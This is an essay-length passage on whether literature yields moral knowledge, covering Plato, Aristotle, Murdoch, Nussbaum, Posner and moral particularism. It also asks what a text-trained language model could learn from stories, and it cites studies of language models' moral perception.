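# Literature as a source of moral knowledge, and what a machine could learn from it

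## What it could mean to learn morality from literature

Parents read fables to children, and schools assign novels, partly in the belief that stories make people wiser about how to live. Philosophers use the term literary cognitivism for the more general view that literature can give knowledge or understanding of the world, and that this is part of its value as literature. Whether literature can give moral knowledge is one of the oldest questions in the philosophy of art. The question now also applies to computer systems that learned much of what they can do from text, a good deal of it stories.

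### The ancient quarrel

In Book X of Plato's *Republic*, the character Socrates speaks of "an ancient quarrel between philosophy and poetry" and takes philosophy's side. Poetry here means mainly epic and drama, which Athenians heard in performance. Homer's admirers treated his poems as a guide for their whole lives.

Socrates brings two charges against tragic poetry. The first is that poets can portray things convincingly without understanding them. A god makes the Form of the bed, the single pattern that all beds share; a carpenter makes a particular bed; and a painter copies how the carpenter's bed looks from one side. The tragic poet also copies appearances, so he can write a convincing general without knowing how to command an army. When Socrates asks which city Homer governed well, or which war he helped to win, nobody can name one. The second charge is that poetry harms its audience.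 A decent man who has lost a son restrains his grief, but in the theatre he weeps along with a wailing hero, and indulging that feeling makes his own grief harder to restrain. Earlier in the dialogue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) explains, Socrates also worries that someone who performs a character's lines from youth onwards may take on the character's habits.

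So Socrates banishes the poets, except those who write hymns to the gods and praises of famous men. He would let the others return if lovers of poetry could show, in prose, that it is useful to human life as well as pleasant. Modern literary cognitivists are in effect making that case.

Defenders of literature as a source of moral knowledge like to quote Plato's student Aristotle, who says in the *Poetics* that poetry is "more philosophic and of graver import than history". He reasons that a historian reports what Alcibiades did, while a poet shows what a certain kind of person would probably or necessarily do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Aesthetics* (2021) advises against reading this as a claim that poets convey universal truths about life. On this reading, Aristotle took pleasure to be the aim of poetry, and he wanted plausible events because an audience that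 stops believing in the plot stops feeling pity and fear. He therefore defends the poets without making them teachers of morals. Even so, an invented case can carry general information about how people behave if the poet portrays that kind of person accurately, which Plato questioned.

### Literature, narrative and fiction

The Greek argument about poetry ran together three things that philosophers now separate.

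Narrative is the broadest category. Currie (2011), in *Narrative*, includes any means of telling a story, true or invented and in any medium, so a newspaper report qualifies and an exposition of legal principles does not. Writers disagree about what turns a list of events into a story. The novelist E. M. Forster thought that "the king died and then the queen died" lacks a plot, and that adding "of grief" supplies one because it gives the cause of her death. The philosopher Noël Carroll also defines narrative by causal connection. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, disagrees, using Aristotle's example of a statue of a murdered man that falls on his murderer and kills him. Even if the fall was pure accident, this makes a good story because it brings the audience's indignation to a satisfying close. If Velleman is right, a reader can finish a story feeling strongly that she has understood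 the events without having learned anything about their causes.

Fiction is not the same as falsehood. If it were, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out, a physics textbook with mistakes would be fiction, and a historical novel whose invented events all happened to be true would not. Many philosophers start instead from Kendall Walton's idea of make-believe, in which readers treat a novel's sentences as a record of events, much as children treat tree stumps as bears. Friend, in *Fiction as a Genre*, replies that true stories invite imagining too. To read Ernest Shackleton's account of losing his ship in the Antarctic properly, a reader has to picture the ordeal. Friend takes fiction and non-fiction to be genres that writers, publishers and critics maintain through their practices. Readers were outraged when James Frey's memoir of drug abuse, *A Million Little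 Pieces*, turned out to contain fabrications, but no one would have minded them if he had published the book as a novel.

Literature is harder to define than either. The encyclopedia article *Literature, Philosophy of* rejects the old idea that literature is a special way of using language, since advertisers also use figures of speech and novelists can imitate scientific reports. A more promising proposal is that literature is a changing practice, which currently centres on the novel, the short story, drama and poetry but can include other writing that offers readers similar rewards.

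Literature, narrative and fiction don't always occur together. A true memoir can be literature and narrative without being fiction. A lyric poem is literature, but it may not tell a story or invent any characters. A four-line vignette in an ethics paper, in which a stranger must choose whom to pull from a river, is fiction and narrative but not literature. So anyone who credits novels with a moral benefit needs to explain where the benefit comes from. If it comes from narrative, court reports should provide it too. If fiction is enough, the vignette might also provide it. A good summary of a novel would lose the benefit only if it depends on literary form.

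### Six things a reader might gain

"Learning morality" is vague too, and an invented story helps to separate its meanings. Joan tells her friend Petra, in confidence, that she has been seeing a doctor about her memory. Petra is worried and mentions it to the head of the school where they both teach. Everything she says is true. By summer Joan has lost her classes and Petra has them. At the farewell party Petra makes a warm speech about Joan's honesty, and she has remembered to order the lemon cake Joan likes. Joan eats it and thanks her.

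If a good writer told this story at full length, a reader might come away with a true moral proposition, for instance that one can betray a friend without telling a lie. Someone who had never read the story could learn that from the sentence alone. A reader might also gain skill in judging, which is the ability to judge new cases well, such as a brother who lets slip a diagnosis or a nurse who reports an unsafe surgeon she is fond of. Moral perception is the ability to notice what matters morally in a particular situation before applying any rule. A reader who has gained it notices that a colleague who asks, in a kind voice, how somebody is "really" coping is fishing for information.

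Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. The reader can explain why Petra's concern does not excuse her. She can also say what might have excused Petra, such as the pupils being in danger and Petra speaking to Joan first. The reader may also learn what an experience is like, in this case thanking the person who took your work while a roomful of people admire her generosity. Finally, the story may change the reader's motives or conduct, so that she keeps the next secret or telephones a friend she has let down.

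A person can have some of these six things without the others. A confidence trickster may notice a widow's loneliness sooner than her own children do, and a loyal friend may keep every secret without being able to say why keeping them matters. Evidence that readers acquire one of the six is therefore poor evidence that they acquire the others.

How much these gains differ also depends on one's view of what moral claims are. Harold, in *Literary Cognitivism*, points to expressivism, the theory that moral claims express attitudes such as plans or concerns rather than beliefs about the world. For an expressivist, accepting the proposition about betrayal already means that what one cares about has changed somewhat, so the first and last gains on the list are much closer than they appear.

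### The claim and its denial

Literary cognitivists must show more than that readers learn from literature. Gibson (2008) observes in *Cognitivism and the Arts* that people can learn from anything, including a sample of ice, which can teach them about the polar icecaps, and a person's shoes, which can teach them about that person's taste. Cognitivists about art claim that the insight is in the work and that the reader finds it there, rather than merely having it while reading.

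Cognitivists differ in how much they claim for literature. Harold calls those who think it yields propositional knowledge "strong" cognitivists and those who think it yields another kind "weak" cognitivists. Weak cognitivists may point to new ways of seeing, or to coming to care about what one already knew. Their claims are easier to believe, but the meaning of "knowledge" can become so loose that hardly anyone would bother to deny them.

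Gibson gathers four arguments against treating literature as a source of knowledge. First, novelists do not assert the true statements in their novels, which work like stage scenery. Second, they give no evidence or argument. Third, their characters do not exist. Fourth, creativity may be admirable precisely as an escape from the world, which would make it odd to praise it as a report on the world. The second argument looks the most damaging. Gibson compares a T-shirt that declares golfers to be better lovers with a scientific study that reaches the same conclusion, but only the study gives anyone a reason to believe it. The third argument is weaker than it looks, because physicists and philosophers also reason about invented cases. But unlike most novelists, they surround those cases with premises and conclusions.

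Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen, whose position Harold sets out, deny something different. They agree that the best literature develops themes of lasting human importance, but they hold that a reader who starts to ask whether a theme yields a true thesis has stopped reading the work as literature. One could accept all of this and still think that novels make people wiser as a by-product. Whether the wisdom is only a by-product matters a great deal to a critic, but it need not matter to a learner who simply wants the wisdom.

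A worse possibility is that readers gain only a false sense of understanding, which they cannot easily tell from real understanding. William Styron, a white novelist, tried in *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967) to imagine the mind of a black slave, and critics feared that white readers would finish it believing, falsely, that they now understood what slavery had been like.

### A learner made of text

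A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, including novels and memoirs, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

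Predicting the next word can depend on the moral details of a story. Suppose Joan's story stops at "Joan ate the cake and". A model will predict the next words better if something inside it tracks who knows what, who has wronged whom, and what people tend to do in a room full of colleagues. Training rewards tracking these things, but it doesn't reward being right about betrayal. If the writer had thought Petra blameless, the model that gave the highest probability to the writer saying so would get the lowest penalty, whether or not she was.

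Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. Developers may supply examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict in the same way as before. They may also use reward, where a human rater or an automatic scorer grades the model's own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If raters dislike what Petra did, their grades can make the model advise against it, whatever the novels in its training text contain. So a finished model's good advice about friendship is weak evidence about what it learned from literature.

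The philosophical question is simpler if we imagine a text-only learner, which learns only from written language and has no body, needs or history of its own. This is an idealisation, since current models also take in images and sound, and developers train them by having them act, for example by running programs and being rewarded according to the result. Still, any benefit that a text-only learner could obtain requires only text, and a benefit it could not obtain might still be available to real systems, which have more to learn from.

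Plato's complaint about Homer fits such a learner rather well, since it would write fluently about generalship without having commanded anyone. But the same pages of the *Republic* offer a more generous comparison. The flute-player knows from use which flutes are good, and the flute-maker, who listens to the player, gets correct belief about them without knowledge. A learner that has taken in what millions of people wrote about being betrayed looks more like the flute-maker than like the painter of beds, at least where those people were telling the truth. No feature of style reliably separates fiction from fact, so the learner would have to rely on reviews, catalogues and news reports about people like Frey, which it could at least learn from because they are also text.

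Gibson asks of every defence of literature whether the benefit comes from the text or from the reader. According to Harold, Carroll says that a story draws on memories and intuitions the reader already has. Peter Kivy, another philosopher of art, thinks that readers test a novel's claims against their own lives in the days after they finish it. In both accounts, much of the benefit depends on the reader. For a learner that has only text, it then matters which parts of what a reader brings could have come from other texts and which could come only from living.

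Joan's story contains no sentence about betrayal without lies, so a reader has to infer that such betrayal is possible and find support for the claim somewhere. Skill in judging takes practice on many cases and some way of being corrected. Readers can notice the lemon cake because the writer picked it out, but nobody picks out such details in an office. The story may show a reader why Petra did wrong, or only remind them of what they had understood for years. A reader who has never been betrayed must imagine what it is like to stand at that party by drawing on smaller hurts, and a text-only learner has had none. If the story makes someone keep the next secret, it seems to work on a concern for friends that they already had. Could a text have created that concern too?

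## Moral perception, and whether only literary form can convey it

A reader who misses the lemon cake will judge Petra too kindly, however good their principles are. Iris Murdoch built much of her moral philosophy on this kind of failure. She thought people go wrong mainly in how they see one another, before they choose anything. Martha Nussbaum went further, arguing that only certain novels can fully state some of the truths about seeing well. Murdoch's claim is easier to defend, and a person can accept it without accepting Nussbaum's.

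### M and her daughter-in-law

Murdoch published twenty-six novels and taught philosophy at Oxford from 1948 to 1963, when R. M. Hare's moral theory was the most influential there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains, Hare took moral statements to be prescriptions, which tell everyone in relevantly similar circumstances what to do. He held that people all face the same facts and freely choose which values to apply to them, and that their private thoughts matter morally only when they lead to decisions and actions. Murdoch aimed her essay "The Idea of Perfection" mainly at Stuart Hampshire, because she thought his *Thought and Action* (1959) gave the fullest defence of the view of human beings behind Hare's theory.

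Murdoch's counterexample is a mother-in-law, M, who believes that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque and "tiresomely juvenile", but never lets it show. To keep behaviour out of the story, Murdoch supposes that D has since moved away or died. M then begins to wonder about herself, admits that she is snobbish and jealous, and makes an effort to look at D again. Over time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and "delightfully youthful" rather than juvenile.

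If this is moral progress, then Hampshire's picture is incomplete, since M's effort led to no outward act. M has probably acquired a disposition that would show if D came back, as a defender of Hampshire could point out, but she would then act differently because she saw D differently, which is what she had worked to do.

The example is also a problem for Hare, because M could have passed his test from the start. She could have prescribed the rule "Be polite to a vulgar daughter-in-law" for every mother-in-law, and she followed it. Her mistake was seeing D as vulgar. Hare could answer that M's facts stayed the same and only her attitude changed, since the same giggle can strike one person as juvenile and another as youthful. Murdoch therefore needs M to have discovered something about D. She stipulates that M's new view is accurate, but admits that in another case it might not be. So the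 story describes what moral discovery would be like if there is a truth about D to discover, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

Murdoch thought M's first view was typical. She believed the "fat, relentless ego" does harm mostly through fantasy, which gives us a false picture of the other person. This differs from ordinary selfishness, because M wasn't trying to get anything out of D. Murdoch's remedy is attention, a word she took from the French philosopher and mystic Simone Weil and defined as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention can fail at several points. M might never have noticed that D deserved a second look, or she might have tried to think about D and ended up thinking about her own grievances. She might also have kept her mind on D and still seen her through resentment.

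Attention requires more than accuracy. Julius King, a character in one of Murdoch's novels, sees other people's vanity very clearly and uses what he sees to hurt them. The ego also isn't the only source of distortion. M's snobbery is about class, and she presumably picked it up from the people around her. The encyclopedia criticizes Murdoch for neglecting such social sources of blindness, and quotes Nussbaum making the same criticism. Novels can be one of these sources, because they too pass on stereotypes.

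Murdoch's story of M and D takes one paragraph to tell, and a reader can follow it completely without a novel. Most philosophers who discuss M and D know them only from Murdoch's few pages. An argument that moral perception needs literary form therefore has to rest on something other than this example.

### Nussbaum's argument from form

Nussbaum first presented a paper on Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* to the American Philosophical Association in 1980, and she has defended versions of its argument since. In *Literature and Ethical Theory* (2003), she takes the argument's main premises from Aristotle.

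The argument starts from the claim that many different kinds of things are worth caring about, and that no single scale measures them all. A teacher who has to choose between keeping a friend's secret and keeping her pupils safe loses something either way, and what she keeps does not replace it.

The next premise gives priority to perceiving particulars. Aristotle says that "the discernment rests with perception", meaning that no general formula fixes how far a person may go before deserving blame. "Keep your friends' secrets" does not tell anyone which remark to a head teacher counts as giving one away. (Moral particularists go further and deny that moral judgement depends on a supply of true principles at all.)

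Emotions are part of moral perception. Nussbaum holds that they contain beliefs about how things are and what is important. On this view, someone who watches a friend being humiliated and feels nothing has failed to take in part of what happened.

Singleton's *Henry James* quotes the premise that brings literature into the argument, Nussbaum's claim in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that literary form is itself "a part of content". In James's *The Ambassadors*, for example, Mrs Newsome, a woman of firm principle, speaks in crisp, straight sentences. Lambert Strether, whom she has sent to Europe to fetch her son home, learns to respond to each situation as it comes, and his sentences grow hesitant and awkward. Each way of talking suggests how much the speaker thinks there is to notice. Similarly, a treatise in level, impersonal prose suggests that the general features of a situation are the ones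 that matter. Nussbaum concludes that an ethics of plural values, fine perception and intelligent emotion needs a style to match, and that certain novels, above all James's late ones, have it.

Even-toned prose may suggest that only general features matter, but a writer can use it to deny this, as Aristotle did and as Nussbaum does in her essays. So the thesis that particulars matter cannot be what a treatise leaves out. Singleton notices that Nussbaum's wording became more cautious. In 1990 she held that only the narrative artist's language could state certain truths fittingly and accurately. By 1998 she made the weaker and more plausible claim that readers needed James to investigate Aristotle's view "fully and fairly", and she allowed that Kantian and Utilitarian ethics can probably do without such help.

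### What a paraphrase of James loses

*The Golden Bowl* (1904) is the argument's main test case. Adam Verver, a rich American, and his daughter Maggie are unusually close. Maggie marries an Italian prince, Amerigo, and Adam marries Maggie's friend Charlotte, who has an affair with Amerigo. Maggie tries to save both marriages without an open confrontation. To do that, she has to part from her father, who will take Charlotte to America.

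In the conversation where Adam brings himself to offer this, he comes to see his daughter Maggie in a new way. One might paraphrase the change as "Adam realised that Maggie was a grown woman with a sexual life of her own." But Adam knew that already, since Maggie has a husband and a child. James has him picture her as a creature floating and shining in a warm summer sea. This shows that he can now think of her passion with pleasure, where another father might have felt alarm or injury. Nussbaum says of this scene that moral knowledge is a way of "taking in what is there, with imagination and feeling", and not simply a grasp of propositions or particular facts. M's case is similar, since she too learned few new facts.

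A defender of paraphrase can revise the sentence to "Adam saw with delight, and without resentment, that Maggie was a grown woman." This is better, and more clauses would improve it further. Each revision recovers some content, so it is hard to name one truth in the scene that only James's words could state. The revisions also tell the reader what she would otherwise have to work out for herself.

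Another passage makes that second loss clearer. Charlotte is showing visitors round the gallery in a high, quavering voice that Maggie hears as a cry of pain. Maggie looks across at her father, Adam, who has tears in his eyes. James lists what overcomes him, including "the shame, the pity, the better knowledge", before Adam blushes and turns away. Anyone summarizing the scene would have to say whether Adam knows about the affair or report that it is unclear. James does neither, so a reader has to study Adam's face much as Maggie does. Nussbaum's strongest claim is about what the reader is doing here. She says that the novel represents ethical deliberation and also "incites it", so that reading well is already a kind of moral exercise. The exercise even includes practice in when to stop looking. Maggie finally hides her face so as not to watch her husband too closely, and Nussbaum takes this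 as mercy.

The argument from form is therefore more convincing about practice than about truths that no one could state in another form. But the practice is easier than moral perception in real life. Nussbaum thinks novels have an advantage because readers are free of the personal jealousies that blind them at home. M's difficulty was jealousy, which no reader feels towards D. Nussbaum grants that bias makes people's own struggles harder, and she hopes that readers will carry over what they have practised. Close study of James can't settle whether they do.

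### Wicked readers and rival novels

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argues in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997) that immersion in literature does not make people better. Germany was perhaps the most cultured nation in the world, yet many cultured Germans served Hitler willingly. Oliver Wendell Holmes was probably the best-read judge in the history of the US Supreme Court, yet he upheld compulsory sterilisation with the remark that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Professors of literature seem to lead no better lives than anyone else. The classics are full of slavery, rape and anti-Semitism that their authors apparently approved of. Posner accepts that a few works might improve their readers, but he calls them a skewed sample.

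These cases show that reading does not guarantee goodness. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect, because nobody knows what Holmes would have written had he read less. They also concern conduct, while Nussbaum's claim is primarily about perception, and Julius King shows that a very perceptive person can still behave badly. But if better perception need never show in behaviour, Posner can fairly ask how anyone would find out that novels supply it.

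Nussbaum concedes that her claim covers only a few works she loves and others like them, not literature as such. She writes that for every reader whom Faulkner or Dickens teaches to embrace people with mental disabilities, dozens will absorb crude stereotypes of them from other fiction. She also accepts that novels will do little for someone who is thoroughly corrupt. She still claims that the right novels can help a reader of fairly good character who reads them critically. Posner's examples don't refute that claim, but it is much more modest than the one he set out to attack. It also still faces his other question of why a novel should be a more direct way to gain such knowledge than history, science or talking to people.

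Maitzen (2006), in *Martha Nussbaum and the Moral Life of Middlemarch*, accepts that form carries ethical meaning but thinks Nussbaum chose the wrong author in Henry James. Maitzen argues that James's late prose is so difficult that it shuts most readers out. His narrator claims to mix with the characters as an equal while controlling everything, and withholds the information readers need to reach a verdict. Since ethics involves deciding as well as perceiving, Maitzen fears that James's admirers will become perceptive but unable to decide.

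She prefers George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Eliot's narrator begins a chapter with Dorothea, breaks off to ask "but why always Dorothea?", and turns to her elderly husband, Casaubon, whom most readers dislike. Later, when Casaubon learns that his heart may kill him, the narrator first describes him as a black figure pacing among yew trees, then moves from "We must all die" to "I must die—and soon" before returning to "Mr Casaubon". The change of pronoun takes readers from watching him to recognising a fear they share with him. They do for Casaubon roughly what M did for D, without forgetting his faults.

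Eliot also states her principle directly. Scratches on a polished surface run in every direction, but a candle held near them makes them seem to form circles around the flame. The narrator explains that the scratches are events and the candle is a person's egoism. This is nearly a paraphrase of Murdoch, and it appears in a novel. If *Middlemarch* is as good a moral guide as Maitzen says, then moral perception doesn't require James's hesitant style, and general statements don't spoil it. The remaining argument for literary form is that it moves readers between points of view, which many kinds of writing can do.

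### Aristotle's ally, and whether novels need theory

Maitzen also suspects that Nussbaum's argument is circular. Nussbaum reads James as the perfect expression of Aristotelian ethics, but her alternative to conventional theory grew out of her love of James, so the two would be expected to agree. A reader who chose other novels might have found a different ethics. Nussbaum admits part of this. A committed Utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, has no reason independent of theory to look for ethical understanding in James.

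Her reply appeals to a method that Henry Sidgwick, a Utilitarian, and John Rawls, a Kantian, both accepted. It starts from considered convictions and tests them and the main theories against each other. Fairness then requires considering each theory in its strongest form, and Aristotle's account of perception is so compressed that it needs James's fiction to fill it out. This is a good reason for a Utilitarian to read *The Golden Bowl*. But it makes the novel part of the case for one theory, and a Utilitarian may read it carefully and still disagree.

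Singleton accepts that James can be Aristotle's ally in some ways, but argues that he can be Kant's ally in the same ways. Kant, whose ethics rests on general principles, also held that we need judgement to decide whether a case falls under a rule. If we used a further rule to decide, applying that rule would take judgement too, and so on without end. A Kantian therefore needs to look closely at particular cases as much as an Aristotelian does, and can practise this by reading James. It is also unclear whether Aristotle would approve of Maggie, who tells Charlotte a direct lie to protect a false harmony. If Singleton is right, the charge of circularity is much weaker, because readers with other theories have their own reasons to read the novel, but the novel also gives them less reason to favour Aristotle.

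Cora Diamond, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, raises the opposite objection. Nussbaum calls her own view an "alliance" of novels and theory, and she takes Diamond to hold that people who have learned to see well from Dickens or James should stop looking for an ethical theory. Diamond's best point is that many theorists write as if the moral facts of a situation were obvious and the only problem were what to do about them. They build into their accounts of moral thinking a mistake that obtuse people make in ordinary life. Diamond adds that seeing the moral interest of literature requires recognising that gestures, manners and turns of speech can express moral character.

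Nussbaum agrees with nearly all of this but denies that it counts against theory as such, since Aristotle and Kant knew that moral perception is difficult. She also argues that people who give up explicit theory still rely on theory, because ordinary thinking is full of half-remembered economics, religion and prejudice. She adds that somebody has to decide which novels to trust, and that novels favour characters who resemble their readers. A theory of human dignity can remind those readers of distant people whom no novelist has made vivid to them.

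M's case partly supports each position. She corrected herself by looking again, without a theory. But a woman who had never thought of snobbery as a fault might not have known that she needed to look again, and she could have learned this from a general idea about class. Judging by such cases, the alliance is the better position, though Diamond is right that a theory can also lead someone to decide too early which details count.

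### Who picks out the details

Adam's blush may be hard to interpret, but readers know it matters because a writer put it on the page. They know the lemon cake matters for the same reason. Even the subtlest novelist selects details in this way, which Singleton counts as a disadvantage of novels compared with real life.

Short moral test cases point readers even more clearly to what is important. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) list the methods in *Discerning What Matters*. Writers leave out irrelevant details, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and present the case as a dilemma. They can also rely on readers to assume that anything mentioned is relevant. The team suspected that such cases made language models look more perceptive than they were, and ran two experiments to test this.

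In the first study, six models and members of the public answered questions about twelve published vignettes, including which features mattered morally. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs. A statistical model converted the results into a score β for each system, with the human answers set at zero, so that a system beats the human answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). On identifying the morally relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33, a win rate of about 58%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, or about 53%. No model did significantly worse than people on any question.

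For the second experiment, the team used twelve unpublished scenarios, removed the morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out features fell to −0.35, which means it would win about 41% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, while the other three models did about as well as people. The team also tested professional philosophers this time, and they did no better than the public.

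The reversal fits the worry about ready-made scenes, but it is modest evidence. Each experiment used only twelve cases, with different human respondents and judges. The researchers also chose the best human answer to each case, which set a higher standard than an average person's answer would. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Newer tests have mixed results, which depend partly on the model. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before unrelated moral choices. Unpleasant passages made a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the right action in clear cases. The larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift in several tests.

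*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) then reported a more optimistic result for eight models from 2026. The researchers wrote 1,000 cases with the help of AI and asked each model to list the morally relevant features, with and without added noise such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity ran from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently had little effect on their content. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same bland list every time would score perfectly. The instructions also told the models to look for moral features, whereas M had to notice for herself that she needed to look, which was half of her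 achievement.

Point of view, which matters so much in *Middlemarch*, also affects models' moral judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling everyday disputes from another point of view changes whom models blame, even when the retelling adds no moral evidence. The changes are concentrated in borderline cases. Eliot's shift to Casaubon's point of view does add evidence, because readers learn what he fears. A good reader should respond to that evidence but not to a mere change of narrator. Nearly all of the 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changed their judgements depending on the consequences of an act, its emotional salience or the closeness of the people involved. Nussbaum wants a perceptive judge to have some of this sensitivity, so instability alone doesn't show that a model perceives badly.

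None of these tests measures attention in Murdoch's sense, which has to be loving as well as accurate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if competence requires motivation and concern for others. A model without that concern could still notice a great deal, as Julius King does.

A text-only learner would lack one source of M's blindness, her possessiveness about her son. But it would take in the opinions that people like M have written about people like D. To predict a novel well, it must also anticipate which gesture the novelist will mention next, so it can learn which details perceptive writers pick out. It does not see the details they passed over. A trial transcript and a good reporter's account of the same trial would be better for that, because the learner could compare what people said with what the reporter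 thought worth telling.

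## Learning from cases instead of principles

A reader can notice that Petra ordered Joan's favourite cake without knowing how to judge it. In another story, the same act would count in Petra's favour. A reader who has judged one case well might carry a principle over to the next. But if stories taught only principles, a much shorter list of those principles would teach as much. Moral particularists think people can learn from cases without extracting principles from them. If they are right, a large collection of cases, such as a library of novels, might teach a person or a text-only learner something that no list of rules contains.

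### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop particularism. He starts from holism, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. He applies this to reasons of every kind, and the first example in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is nonmoral. If something looks red to a woman, she normally has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, rather than an outweighed reason to believe that it is red.

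Dancy sees no grounds for thinking that moral reasons work differently. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against an unjust law. Wiping a man's brow is considerate, but that doesn't make it any better to wipe a torturer's brow while he works. The truth of a remark usually counts in favour of saying it, but the truth of Petra's remark about Joan was part of what made it a betrayal.

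These examples are a problem even for modest principles. An absolute principle about promises would hold that breaking one is always wrong. In 1930, W. D. Ross defended a weaker, "contributory" principle, on which breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other considerations may outweigh it. Dancy thinks even this is too regular. If someone has promised not to keep her next three promises, breaking one of those three might not count against her act at all.

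Ross's defenders can answer that they described the reason too briefly. Perhaps the full reason for keeping a promise is that one made it freely and that the promised act is not immoral. Dancy replies by separating reasons from the conditions that enable them. If someone promises to do something, the promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced her to promise is not another reason to do it, but without it her promise would not have been a reason. Other conditions disable a reason or change its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a joke, whose being funny is a reason to tell it. An offensive punchline may cancel that reason, and a gloomy mood in the room may strengthen it. Holism depends on this distinction, because if all these conditions were part of the reason, the enlarged reason might count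 the same way in every case.

Dancy moves from holism to particularism. If a feature can be a reason in one case without being one in every case, moral thought does not need principles that fix in advance how features will count. He allows that a few features may always count the same way, but he denies that moral judgement depends on there being such features. An experienced judge knows the range of differences that cruelty can make, much as an English speaker knows the different uses of "and" in "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you're doing?" She learns from past cases what to look for. She may infer that a feature that mattered in one case might matter in another, but never that it must. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that Dancy leaves principles a small role as reminders of the importance a feature can have.

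This would suit novels well, since Joan's story could alert a reader to disclosures made out of kindness without condemning them all. But Dancy's account explains little about how the learning happens. *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's account of imagination to explain it more fully.

### Kindness without a code

In "Virtue and Reason", John McDowell (1979) reaches a similar view by considering the virtue of kindness. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it because he recognises that it does, unlike a lioness, who defends her cubs by instinct. McDowell concludes that this reliability is a form of knowledge, and he denies that anyone could codify it. However carefully people drafted the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically would strike a kind person as wrong. McDowell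 describes such a person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

McDowell expects resistance from people who think that all real reasoning is deduction from rules. The teaching handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) explains that, on this view, nobody should ever have to end an argument about a hard case by saying "You just don't see it," because someone clever enough could always derive the answer. McDowell draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the view fails even in arithmetic, where no formula in a pupil's head guarantees that he will go on adding two as we expect.

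Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles and wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the debate, doubt that this helps particularism. If the argument works, it works for every concept, and a Kantian whose moral law was as secure as the rules of logic would have no reason to worry. Seeing the answer at once also proves little, since a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, even if grammar has rules.

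### Building in the exceptions

McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and deny that particularism follows. Suppose pleasure is good except when it is malicious. Then whether pleasure is good varies from case to case, as Dancy says, yet the principle "non-malicious pleasure is good" has no exceptions. Dancy objects that such principles, if true, would be "cosmic accidents". But this one would be no accident if being good consisted in being non-malicious pleasure.

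Dancy also objects that the list of exceptions keeps growing, and that the finished list only guarantees that it contains a reason somewhere, rather than being a reason itself. He is probably right about what a reason is, but a principle can mention enabling conditions without calling them reasons. To get from holism to particularism, he must also claim that morality can do without any such finished list.

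In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must have something in common, though it need not be a single feature. They describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she hears that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Her judgement depends on the descriptive facts at every step. She has met only a limited number of cases, yet she can judge new ones. The three philosophers think this would be a mystery unless there were a pattern she could pick up. Perhaps every right act has F1 or F2 or F3, just as every game might have at least one feature from a list although no single feature is common to them all.

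Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies. One is that if the common pattern were simple enough to learn, somebody should have stated it by now. Another draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like and not what all birds share. People may also learn defaults such as "birds fly", which they drop when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. McDowell's own answer is that the things an evaluative concept groups together may have nothing in common that can be described in neutral terms, so a learner has to share a community's way of life. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who dances in a colourful costume for his aged parents. His Chinese neighbours recognise filial piety, while a foreigner may watch him several times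 without understanding why he does it.

The replies show that a learner does not have to find one feature, or even one list, that fits every case. But typical features and defaults are patterns too, and somebody could write down how much each counts and what overrides it. The foreigner's difficulty is more serious, though the foreigner might overcome it by living among the neighbours or reading enough of what they have written.

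### A learner with three cases

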